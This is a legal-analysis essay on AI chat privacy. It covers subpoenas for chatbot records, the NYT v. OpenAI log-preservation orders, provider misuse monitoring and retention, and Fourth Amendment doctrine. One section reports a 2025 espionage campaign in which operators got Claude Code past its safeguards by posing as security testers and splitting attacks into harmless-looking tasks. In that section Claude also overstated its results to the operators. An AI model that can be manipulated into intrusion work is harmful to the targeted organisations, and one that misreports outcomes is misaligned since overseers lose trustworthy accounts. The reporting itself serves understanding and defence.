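In Heppner's case the government already had the documents, and his lawyers could list the ones they considered privileged. Richard Kim faced a harder problem because prosecutors wanted to get his records from OpenAI. They had charged Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge Corporation, with misleading investors about how he would use their money and then misappropriating it.

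On June 15, 2026, Kim's lawyers asked the court to quash, or cancel, the demand. They argued that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would reveal their privileged communications with him, according to Lee's *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (2026). Lee calls the demand a subpoena, but Judge Lorna Schofield calls it a warrant in the order he quotes. She told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled.

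Kim said he had used AI tools for "case-related research." The government replied that a chatbot is not a lawyer and that its users cannot reasonably expect confidentiality. Later that month, Schofield declined to quash the warrant. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she did not decide whether the search would include privileged material, but left Kim free to claim privilege over specific items later.

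Her approach is sensible if most of an account has nothing to do with the defense. But a privilege claim made after disclosure may come too late, since prosecutors can't forget a strategy they have read. One solution is the agreement in *Heppner*, under which prosecutors set the documents aside unread. It would be harder to apply to a whole ChatGPT account, where a question about defense strategy may appear between a recipe and a travel plan, and a memory entry may contain a lawyer's advice without showing where it came from.

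### How terms of service help both monitoring and prosecutors

Providers use their terms of service to justify monitoring for misuse. The Stored Communications Act does not stop a company from looking at communications stored on its own service, but users can still sue under contract law or other privacy laws. The company's simplest defense is that users agreed to the review. If the company removed the warning that it may review chats from its terms to make them seem more confidential, it would weaken that defense.

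In August 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss a privacy lawsuit by a ChatGPT user who accused it of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI argued that she had consented to its terms and privacy policy, which it said "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)).

The argument could help a prosecutor, even though the case is not about government access. Rakoff used Anthropic's terms in almost the same way. A prosecutor seeking OpenAI's records could quote the company's description of what its users had agreed to. Prosecutors could also make a similar argument under the Fourth Amendment, based on the reservation in *Warshak* about providers that monitor messages.

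OpenAI has been more protective of chats when others want them. In a November 2025 brief in the copyright litigation, OpenAI (2025) argued that privacy interests "weigh heavily against disclosure" of millions of unrelated conversations. The two positions are legally compatible, because a user can let a company share data for some purposes without letting a newspaper's lawyers read it. But telling one court that users have strong privacy interests and another that they agreed to disclosure invites questions about what the agreement meant.

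Other users dispute that they consented. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled users about privacy and let outside companies review their conversations without consent. If such lawsuits succeed, providers will probably write more explicit warnings. Users would then know more about who reads their chats, but they would have a weaker claim to confidentiality under Rakoff's reasoning. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* predicts that disputes over work product will focus mainly on providers' disclaimers.

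Courts could reduce this conflict by asking what the user agreed to and for what purpose. Nora's consent to a safety review need not count as consent to let prosecutors or a hostile litigant read her chats. Providers could help by drafting narrower terms. Dominguez Braswell's order is a useful model because it requires a ban on training and most disclosure to outsiders, but not on review by the provider's own staff. She did not adopt Morgan's proposed wording, which would also have excluded services that allow internal human review. A provider could therefore meet her conditions and still look for misuse, although it would have to give up a broad right to send chats to the authorities at its own discretion.

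### Chat histories in court

Chat histories have begun to appear regularly in court. In August 2026, a *Washington Post* review of public records and local news found 12 cases from the previous two years that cited chat histories (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, because police and private parties don't have to present all the evidence they collect.

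A warrant requirement for providers would have made no difference in several of these cases. Defense lawyers for social media companies obtained the ChatGPT conversations of a teenager who had sued over addiction and mental health problems. In a Michigan dispute, a tire salesman's lawyer volunteered a search of his client's devices, which turned up questions to ChatGPT about whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email. The judge found "compelling evidence" that the salesman had intentionally withheld information and ordered him to pay some of the other side's legal fees.

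Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the *Post* that most people consent when the police ask to search their phones. A privilege could still protect some chats after that, unless courts treated the consent as giving up the privilege too.

### Proposals for an AI privilege

In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers, writing that people increasingly bring "sensitive questions and private concerns" to AI. The proposal leaves open whether the privilege would cover every chat or only medical and legal ones, and what exceptions it would have.

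Courts could in theory create such a privilege themselves. The Supreme Court recognized one for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), partly because patients will not speak frankly if they fear disclosure. A similar argument applies to someone who asks a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. But Laura Abelson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told the *Post* that courts are very unlikely to recognize a privilege for chatbots without new legislation.

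Rakoff adopted Robbins's objection that a chatbot has no professional license and owes the user no fiduciary duty. Lawyers can lose their licenses for betraying a client, but Claude faces no comparable penalty. A legislature could meet part of this objection by imposing duties on the company instead. The concern that any privilege hides relevant evidence would be harder to answer. A broad privilege would have covered the tire salesman's questions about deleted email as well as a patient's questions about an illness.

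Existing privileges also protect less than people may expect. Patti's order shielded Warner's use of ChatGPT but required her to authorize the release of records from her therapists and doctor. The teenager who sued the social media companies had also made his mental health an issue in the case, so a privilege modeled on therapy might not have kept his chats private. Because privileges cover communications rather than the underlying facts, an AI privilege would probably protect Nora's conversation about a diagnosis but not her agent's record of booking a train.

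An ordinary privilege would restrict courts and the people who demand evidence through them, but it would not by itself stop OpenAI from scanning chats or showing them to reviewers. Lawyers also have a professional duty not to reveal clients' secrets, and Altman's comparison could imply a similar duty for AI companies. An AI company's duty would need exceptions for safety. In a Florida case described by the *Post*, OpenAI alerted the FBI after a user repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to murder his ex-girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty to charges based partly on those messages.

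Any such law would also have to specify that safety monitoring does not destroy the privilege. Otherwise a court could follow Rakoff and find that a chat was never confidential because the provider had reserved the right to read it. The law would also need a rule for incidents. If a user's agent injured someone else, the victim might need the chats to show what the user requested and what the system did. A privilege that let the user withhold them could also protect the company from evidence of its own mistakes, which is a reason for caution when an AI company proposes one.

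## The New York Times v. OpenAI: deleted chats kept by court order

Heppner, Warner and Kim were all parties to the cases in which someone sought their chats. In the copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI, however, the court's orders covered the conversations of millions of people who had no part in the dispute.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles. The Times and several other publishers wanted to show that OpenAI had trained its models on their work and that ChatGPT repeated that work to users. ChatGPT's logs were the best evidence of what users had received, and OpenAI was deleting some of them.

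### The order to keep deleted chats

A company that is sued must stop destroying evidence that may be relevant, even if it normally deletes that kind of data. The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), set out the usual rules in a later motion. The duty to preserve evidence begins when a company knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter in a lawsuit. If the company loses electronic evidence it should have kept, the judge can order steps to repair the harm to the other side. If it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company.

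In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep all of them, Law360 reports, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep those chats without a court order. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Wang told the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase.

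OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the affected customers included businesses that use the API, a connection for building OpenAI's models into other products.

| Type of account | OpenAI's normal practice | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Removes a deleted chat within 30 days | OpenAI had to keep it |
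| Ordinary API account | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Removes a deleted chat within 30 days | Not covered |
| API account with zero data retention | Never logs inputs or outputs | Nothing to keep |

If Nora had deleted a chat about the clinic in June 2025, it would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy.

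At a hearing on May 27, Wang tried to reassure users that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever," according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the litigation, who left the order in place on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

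That inference is plausible for some users, but people also delete chats about illnesses, debts and their bosses. It could justify keeping everyone's chats only because OpenAI had told the court it could not preserve just the ones that mentioned the publishers' work.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In an October update, Lightcap said the company would go on storing some data from April to September, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

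### Why users could not challenge the order

At least two users tried to intervene, meaning to join the lawsuit to protect their own interests. Jason Bramble tried on behalf of his company, Spark Innovations, but a company can appear in federal court only through a lawyer. Aidan Hunt, who represented himself, filed a motion in June 2025. According to Ars Technica's *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, he had learned of the order from an online forum. He argued that the order violated his Fourth Amendment and due process rights. He also pointed out that an order limited to ChatGPT's outputs would still expose users' questions, because the answers often restate them.

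An outsider can intervene as of right only if they have an interest in the subject of the lawsuit that the existing parties do not adequately represent. A judge may also admit someone whose claim shares a legal or factual question with the case, if this would not unduly delay it. Hunt struggled to meet either test, because the lawsuit was about copyright and OpenAI was already arguing for users' privacy. In her *Order* denying his motion, Wang rejected the idea that keeping a private company's data for a lawsuit was mass surveillance, and noted that courts are not law enforcement agencies.

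OpenAI was an imperfect representative of its users. It shared their interest in keeping the chats from the publishers, but it also had its own reasons to withhold evidence. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called its privacy argument "simply a pretext." A judge who suspected they were right might give the argument less weight, even though users' interests were real. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Ars Technica that Hunt's fears were not unfounded.

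The Fourth Amendment gave users little help because a newspaper, not the police, wanted the evidence. Private parties routinely use court rules to demand evidence from each other without a warrant or probable cause.

The opposing argument is that the archive was itself a seizure. A judge is a government official, and a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the chats. Courts generally find a seizure when the government meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of property. Deletion is one of the main ways people control their papers, and the order took that control away for more than four months from users whom nobody suspected of anything. Gorsuch's property argument in *Chatrie*, which relied partly on the user's ability to delete records, and the Colorado decision on copied search histories both give this view some support.

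Even if a court accepted that argument, the seizure would violate the Fourth Amendment only if it was unreasonable. A judge would probably consider it reasonable to store evidence securely for a pending lawsuit. OpenAI had also warned users that it might keep deleted chats if the law required it, so they never had an unconditional right to deletion. The best reason to doubt that the seizure was reasonable is its breadth, because the court ordered OpenAI to keep nearly every consumer's deleted chats to preserve the small number that might mention a publisher's articles.

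### The order to produce 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to examine a sample of the chats in OpenAI's ordinary storage. They first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The two sides then disputed whether the publishers could have the whole sample or only the chats related to their articles.

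In civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other, the evidence must be relevant and the demand proportional to the needs of the case. A judge must limit a demand if the party making it can get the same information in a less burdensome way. OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers could, and offered to search the sample for strings of words from their articles and hand over the matches. The publishers estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their claims, which would be about 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample.

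OpenAI proposed running automated classifiers on the remaining chats to measure what people used ChatGPT for. It had already studied a million messages this way without letting its researchers read them.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that the other chats were relevant to OpenAI's defense of fair use, which permits some copying without a license. OpenAI wanted to show that people mostly used ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work, so it could hardly claim that the chats recording those uses were irrelevant.

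Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. According to the National Law Review, he found that three measures adequately protected users: reducing the sample from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying information, and issuing a protective order that restricted how the parties could use the evidence.

OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that a judge was wrong to order the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without limiting it to the relevant ones. Stein thought the privacy interests were weaker here. As Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains, the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that it could keep them.

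This reasoning is open to criticism because the way a conversation was recorded affects how serious the original intrusion was, but has little to do with whether a stranger needs to read it if it is irrelevant. Stein was also reviewing Wang's order and could overturn it only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, so his ruling does not show that he would have struck the same balance himself.

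OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer users, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's searches, and matching strings of words can miss a close paraphrase. Wang could instead have let the publishers' experts search the sample on OpenAI's computers and take away only what they found. The parties had used a similar arrangement for training data, in a restricted-access room in San Francisco, but the News Plaintiffs say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI engineers later erased some of their search results.

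### What de-identification left in the chats

OpenAI's process removed details such as names, contact information and numeric identifiers. It was not designed to remove private information that did not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances, trading strategies or confidential source code. Wang had declined to make the Times hand over its own AI chat logs, and OpenAI complained that she had been more protective of the newspaper.

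Free text can also identify its author through a combination of ordinary details. Suppose the sample included Nora's clinic chat without her name or email address. The chat might still mention a morning train from a small town, a specialist clinic and a sister with a recent diagnosis. Most readers wouldn't know who she was, but a colleague could recognize her immediately from these details.

In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users after removing their names, and two *Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches. The risk of identification was probably lower in the OpenAI case, because AOL published its data, while only the parties and their experts were to receive the chats. The reporters also had a series of searches by the same woman, which made her easier to identify. But a single long conversation can contain far more about a person than a list of search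 terms.

The protective order reduced the risk of publication but still allowed the publishers' lawyers and experts to read the chats. In *Rajaratnam*, the appeals court had found such an order insufficient because it "would not stop the initial disclosure."

Heavy redaction can make the evidence worthless. OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the result "unusable," and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22, a week before the deadline for collecting evidence. The News Plaintiffs say even this version hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles. Incident investigators could have the same difficulty with redacted logs, because the web address an agent visited may be the detail they need.

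### The dispute over sanctions

After Stein's ruling, the publishers also asked for OpenAI to retrieve and share potentially millions of deleted chats, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026). In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

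In July, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for misconduct. They allege that the company could search its logs all along, misled the court about this for two years, and kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace over a million conversations chosen for the 20-million sample because they no longer existed, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs would have shown substantial copying.

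OpenAI denies misconduct. In its August response to the sanctions motion, it accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's reports that OpenAI called the events routine for a heavily litigated case. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the motion was publicly known.

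If the publishers are right that OpenAI erased chats it had been ordered to keep, some users lost less privacy than the company's announcement implied. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 has no way to check whether a copy still exists.

### How stored data attracts new uses

The 88 million logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March apparently include 78 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI had assembled these by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal effort that included work on stopping ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text. It is reasonable for a court to want them, since they may show how often ChatGPT copied articles before OpenAI installed a filter. But the users could not have known that their chats would help to test a filter and then become evidence in a lawsuit.

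Litigants could also ask courts for records kept for misuse monitoring, such as the flagged chats that Anthropic keeps for up to two years. Police who learned that a suspect had deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 would have good reason to ask OpenAI for the archived copy. Lightcap promised that OpenAI would use the archive only for "meeting legal obligations," but those include complying with search warrants.

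The archive was of little use for safety. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and only for legal purposes, so OpenAI's misuse reviewers could not search it for dangerous accounts. Users lost privacy without the safety benefit that providers usually cite to justify keeping data longer.

The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or the answers. Enterprise customers had weaker protection. OpenAI did store their chats, but Wang clarified that her order did not cover them, and another judge could decide differently. A court might also order a provider to start recording conversations it does not normally store, but that would be a larger step than ordering it to stop deleting conversations it already has.

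Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said of OpenAI's consumer service in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn’t be collecting all this data to begin with." His view is too simple for a provider that also has to detect misuse, but it is a good argument for deleting each kind of record once it has served its purpose.

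The order led some businesses to look for services that would store less. The programmer Simon Willison predicted that paying API customers might switch to providers whose retention promises a court had not overridden, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* described organizations rushing to adopt zero-retention agreements. If an agent run by a customer with such an agreement later caused harm, OpenAI would usually have no prompts or outputs to examine, and investigators would have to rely on the customer's own records.

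## The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic found in its logs

Anthropic used its records to uncover a spying operation in September 2025, when OpenAI was still storing deleted chats that its safety reviewers could not open. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

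### What Anthropic noticed

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. A system that checked one request at a time would probably have missed the campaign. Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack," so it must have been able to compare many requests over time. It does not say how long the group had been active before it detected them.

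Some of the most useful evidence in Anthropic's ten-day inquiry was about timing and volume, which investigators could have measured without reading any of the conversations. At its peak, the group's activity reached several operations per second, far faster than a person could work, and Anthropic used such patterns to estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic also compared the amount of data going into Claude with the amount of text coming out, and concluded that Claude was analyzing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

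Working out what the group had stolen was harder. Claude sometimes told the operators it had obtained credentials that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Relying on Claude's summaries would have led investigators to count too many break-ins, so they had to check the summaries against other evidence, such as the results of the tool calls.

Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, but it has not disclosed how many there were or which records connected them. Providers can link accounts through IP addresses, payment details, registration emails or similarities between prompts. In another espionage case, OpenAI (2025) found that a ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

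During the ten days, Anthropic notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It also informed industry partners, and told the public about the campaign in November. It did not name the victims or the agencies.

### Criticism of the report

Security specialists complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as an attacker's IP addresses or files that other organizations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said it offered nothing that defenders could act on. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value." Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, organizations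 cannot tell whether the same group attacked them.

Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That answer is reasonable for those organizations, but not for a small company outside the group. Anthropic has since become more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, names malware used by a Russian espionage group and includes a section of indicators.

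The critics gave little reason to doubt that the campaign happened, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of who was responsible and how much of the work Claude did. The company also did not report how many uninvolved customers' sessions its staff opened during the inquiry, the figure readers most need to judge the loss of privacy.

### From a classifier's score to a ban

Misuse monitoring usually begins with a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a prompt or answer is to belong to a forbidden category, such as malware. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

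If the score is high enough, the system flags the exchange and may block the answer. Other checks look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each version might score just below the threshold, but together they are easy to recognize.

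A human reviewer may then read the flagged material. For the business customers covered by that policy, Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot change. These controls make casual snooping harder, but customers mostly have to trust Anthropic to enforce them.

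If the reviewer confirms the misuse, investigators look for related accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how much this search can depend on reading content. OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts that had generated social media posts about American technology policy. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports describing their goals and how they avoided detection by social media platforms. OpenAI matched ChatGPT's outputs with posts on X. Even with this evidence, it could not establish which institution the second cluster worked for.

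Sometimes the first clue comes from outside the AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian scam operation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Criminals often use several platforms and sometimes several AI models, so each company may see only part of what they do.

Finally, the provider can ban the accounts, improve its classifiers, warn victims and other companies, or, in an emergency, alert the police.

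Account linking is hardest when a criminal uses someone else's account. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a customer's API key, which lets software use the customer's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Investigators would probably have had to examine some of the customer's own work to separate it from the criminals' requests.

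### How long providers keep the evidence

The providers' policies set these periods:

| Record | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Consumer chat flagged as a violation | Up to two years | No fixed period; longer than 30 days after deletion if security or legal obligations require it |
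| Classifier scores | Up to seven years for a flagged consumer chat | Up to 30 days by default for API use |
| Business use through the API | At least 30 days for its most capable models | Up to 30 days by default |

The table leaves out some important exceptions. Anthropic may keep any chat for as long as necessary to combat violations of its rules. If a user allows training, it may also keep de-identified copies for up to five years. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat, which does not appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. According to its developer guide, it can also keep API logs longer if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

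Anthropic's 30-day minimum took effect in June 2026 and applies even to businesses that had previously arranged for it to store nothing. The company argued in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it cannot detect sophisticated misuse by checking each interaction separately and then discarding it. Many regulated businesses objected. Anthropic now offers eligible customers a temporary exemption, described in *Covered Models*, while it introduces a system that stores the data on customers' own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI is testing a similar approach.

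The espionage case supports keeping logs for weeks more strongly than for years, because Anthropic finished its inquiry in ten days. Two-year-old chats could help investigators recognize a group that returns under new accounts, but neither company has published figures on how often that happens.

### Looking for patterns without reading chats

Anthropic has also developed a system called Clio, which lets its staff study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues described it in 2024. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a short description of each group. The system then removes groups with too few users or conversations and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn that thousands of people used Claude to plan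 trips to clinics, but would not see Nora's chat.

This kind of analysis can find misuse that isn't visible in any single chat. Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. The coordinated pattern broke Anthropic's rules even though the individual conversations did not.

Clio is much less suitable for finding one dangerous person, because the rule that hides small groups to protect privacy would hide that person too. It might also have missed the espionage campaign, because the operators pretended to be security testers and the system could have grouped their sessions with those of real testers. Even if an unusual group had appeared, Anthropic would have had to trace it to specific accounts before banning anyone or warning a victim, and the analysis would then no longer have been anonymous.

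Clio can reduce how much employees read, but it does not reduce what the company collects, since a model has to process every conversation in the sample. The police could still demand the original chats for as long as the company kept them.

### How many innocent chats a good classifier flags

Even a very accurate classifier can expose many innocent conversations to human readers, because harmful ones are rare. In an invented example, a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

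| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats | 990 | 10 |
| Innocent chats | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

Only about one flag in a hundred is correct. If a person spent two minutes on each flag, the company would need about 420 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and they would spend almost all their time reading conversations by people who had done nothing wrong. The conversations would often be unusually sensitive, because the classifier flags subjects such as drugs, violence and suicide. If Nora asked how much of her sister's painkiller would be dangerous, a reviewer might read about the sister's diagnosis while deciding that the question was harmless.

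If the company also kept every flagged chat for two years, it would add about 36 million innocent conversations to its archive each year. Some users would be flagged repeatedly. At the same error rate, someone who had 20 chats a day would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one false flag in a month, assuming the errors were independent.

A second automated check could reduce the number of chats people read. If it kept 99 percent of the correct flags and rejected 99 percent of the false ones, reviewers would see about 980 harmful chats and 1,000 innocent ones. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because both classifiers may well wrongly flag the same innocent questions.

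The provider could also raise the threshold for a flag, but it would then miss more harmful chats. This matters much more when someone reveals a plan for violence in a single conversation than in a campaign like the one in 2025, which involved thousands of requests. The system could miss most of those requests and still notice the rest.

Storing more data can therefore reduce how much of it people read. If the company kept a month of logs, it could wait until an account had several suspicious exchanges before asking a person to look. A nurse who asks about overdoses every week might still be flagged repeatedly, but most one-time false alarms would never reach a reviewer. However, the company would hold a month of everyone's conversations, which the police or a litigant could demand.

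### The law on a provider's own review

Federal privacy law gives providers considerable freedom to monitor their own services. The Stored Communications Act makes it a crime to access stored communications without authorization, but section 2701(c) exempts conduct authorized by the provider of the communication service. If Claude counts as such a service, Anthropic's reviewers can open a stored session without violating that section. If Claude falls outside the Act, the prohibition probably doesn't apply to the session.

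The Act is stricter about disclosure. A provider covered by section 2702 generally cannot give the contents of a customer's communications to outsiders, but it may when necessary to protect its own "rights or property." Anthropic could reasonably argue that reporting people who use its service for break-ins protects the service. The argument is less convincing if Anthropic sends a user's chats to a victim mainly to protect the victim's property, although the user's consent or another exception might apply.

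Non-content records are easier to share. The Act lets a provider give them to anyone except a government body, so Anthropic could tell a targeted company which IP addresses to look for. Anthropic would need an exception to give them to the authorities, such as the one for protecting its rights or property. A 2015 federal law on cybersecurity information, in force during the inquiry, also allowed companies to share technical indicators with the government.

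The Wiretap Act covers the interception of communications as they happen, which could include a classifier checking Nora's prompt when it arrives. Its provider exception allows a company's employees and agents to intercept or use a communication when this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the company's rights or property. Checking for malware fits that language fairly well, but reading chats to develop an unrelated advertising product does not.

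The exception has an old limit that could affect voice assistants. A company that offers the public a "wire communication" service, meaning one that carries the human voice, cannot use random monitoring except to check mechanical or service quality. If a court applied that definition to spoken conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI might find it harder to use the exception to justify random safety checks of speech than of typed prompts.

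OpenAI could avoid the problem by arguing that it is a party to the conversation, since the Wiretap Act usually allows a party to record its own communications. But this defense could weaken users' protection from the government, because the more OpenAI resembles the person Nora is talking to, the more easily a prosecutor can compare it with Miller's bank.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

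None of these statutes settles the constitutional question. If the government required or directed Anthropic's monitoring, the Fourth Amendment would apply to it under the government-agent rule. Courts often ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company searched to help the police or for its own reasons.

Most of the decisions involve images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software flagged one of four images attached to an email as a match and sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, wrote that the center was either a government body or the government's agent, because Congress had given it special duties and powers. He concluded that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's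 search by opening the email, and had conducted a search for the government.

Gorsuch did not hold that AOL was a government agent, and courts have generally treated providers' own scanning as private searches. The law that makes companies report such material does not require them to look for it. In a 2025 case about the messaging app Kik, the Second Circuit agreed that the center is a governmental entity but rejected the defendant's challenge to Kik's search, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken By ECSPs*.

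After a company sends a file to the government, the private-search doctrine lets officers repeat a search that the company has already conducted, but they need a warrant to go further. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an agent opened four email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. The court held that he needed a warrant because opening them revealed what the images showed, which Google had not learned. It threw out Wilson's conviction.

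The Second Circuit accepted the same argument from Ryan Maher in *United States v. Maher* (2024). Google had matched the digital fingerprint of a file in his account with that of an image an employee had seen in someone else's. The government argued that this earlier viewing allowed the police to open Maher's file. The judges disagreed because Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a search of another user's file could not remove Maher's privacy in his own. They also rejected the claim that Google's terms of service had allowed the police to open the file. Maher still lost his appeal because the judges admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

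Other courts have been more favorable to the police. In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit held in *United States v. Brillhart* that an officer could open a matched file without a warrant because she learned nothing important that Google didn't already know. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also allow this for exact matches, while the Fourth Circuit joined the Second and Ninth in requiring a warrant in 2026. Later in July, the D.C. Circuit avoided taking a side in *United States v. Johnson*. Google's video tool could flag modified versions of known material, and the judges knew of no court that had applied the private-search doctrine to an inexact match.

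That distinction matters for AI providers because a classifier that flags a conversation about explosives is making a prediction, not matching the conversation with something a person has already read. In the invented example above, 99 percent of such predictions were wrong. If Anthropic sent a flagged chat to the police without anyone reading it, the officer who opened it would almost certainly learn something new. Even a court that accepted the reasoning in *Brillhart* should therefore hesitate to let the officer read it without a warrant.

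If an Anthropic employee had read the chat first, the police could argue that their own reading only repeated a private search. Human review can therefore stop the company from reporting innocent people, but it may also let the police read the chats it does report without a warrant. Nora could raise these objections, but the suspected hackers in China probably could not have, because the Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad with no substantial connection to the United States generally lack Fourth Amendment rights.

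### Mandatory monitoring and the White House accord

A law that ordered AI companies to scan all chats for weapons plans would probably turn their scanning into a government search. The closest precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), about federal rules on drug and alcohol testing by private railroads. The rules required some tests and only permitted others, but the Supreme Court treated both kinds as government action. It counted the optional tests because the government had removed legal barriers to them, had shown that it wanted railroads to conduct them, and wanted access to the results.

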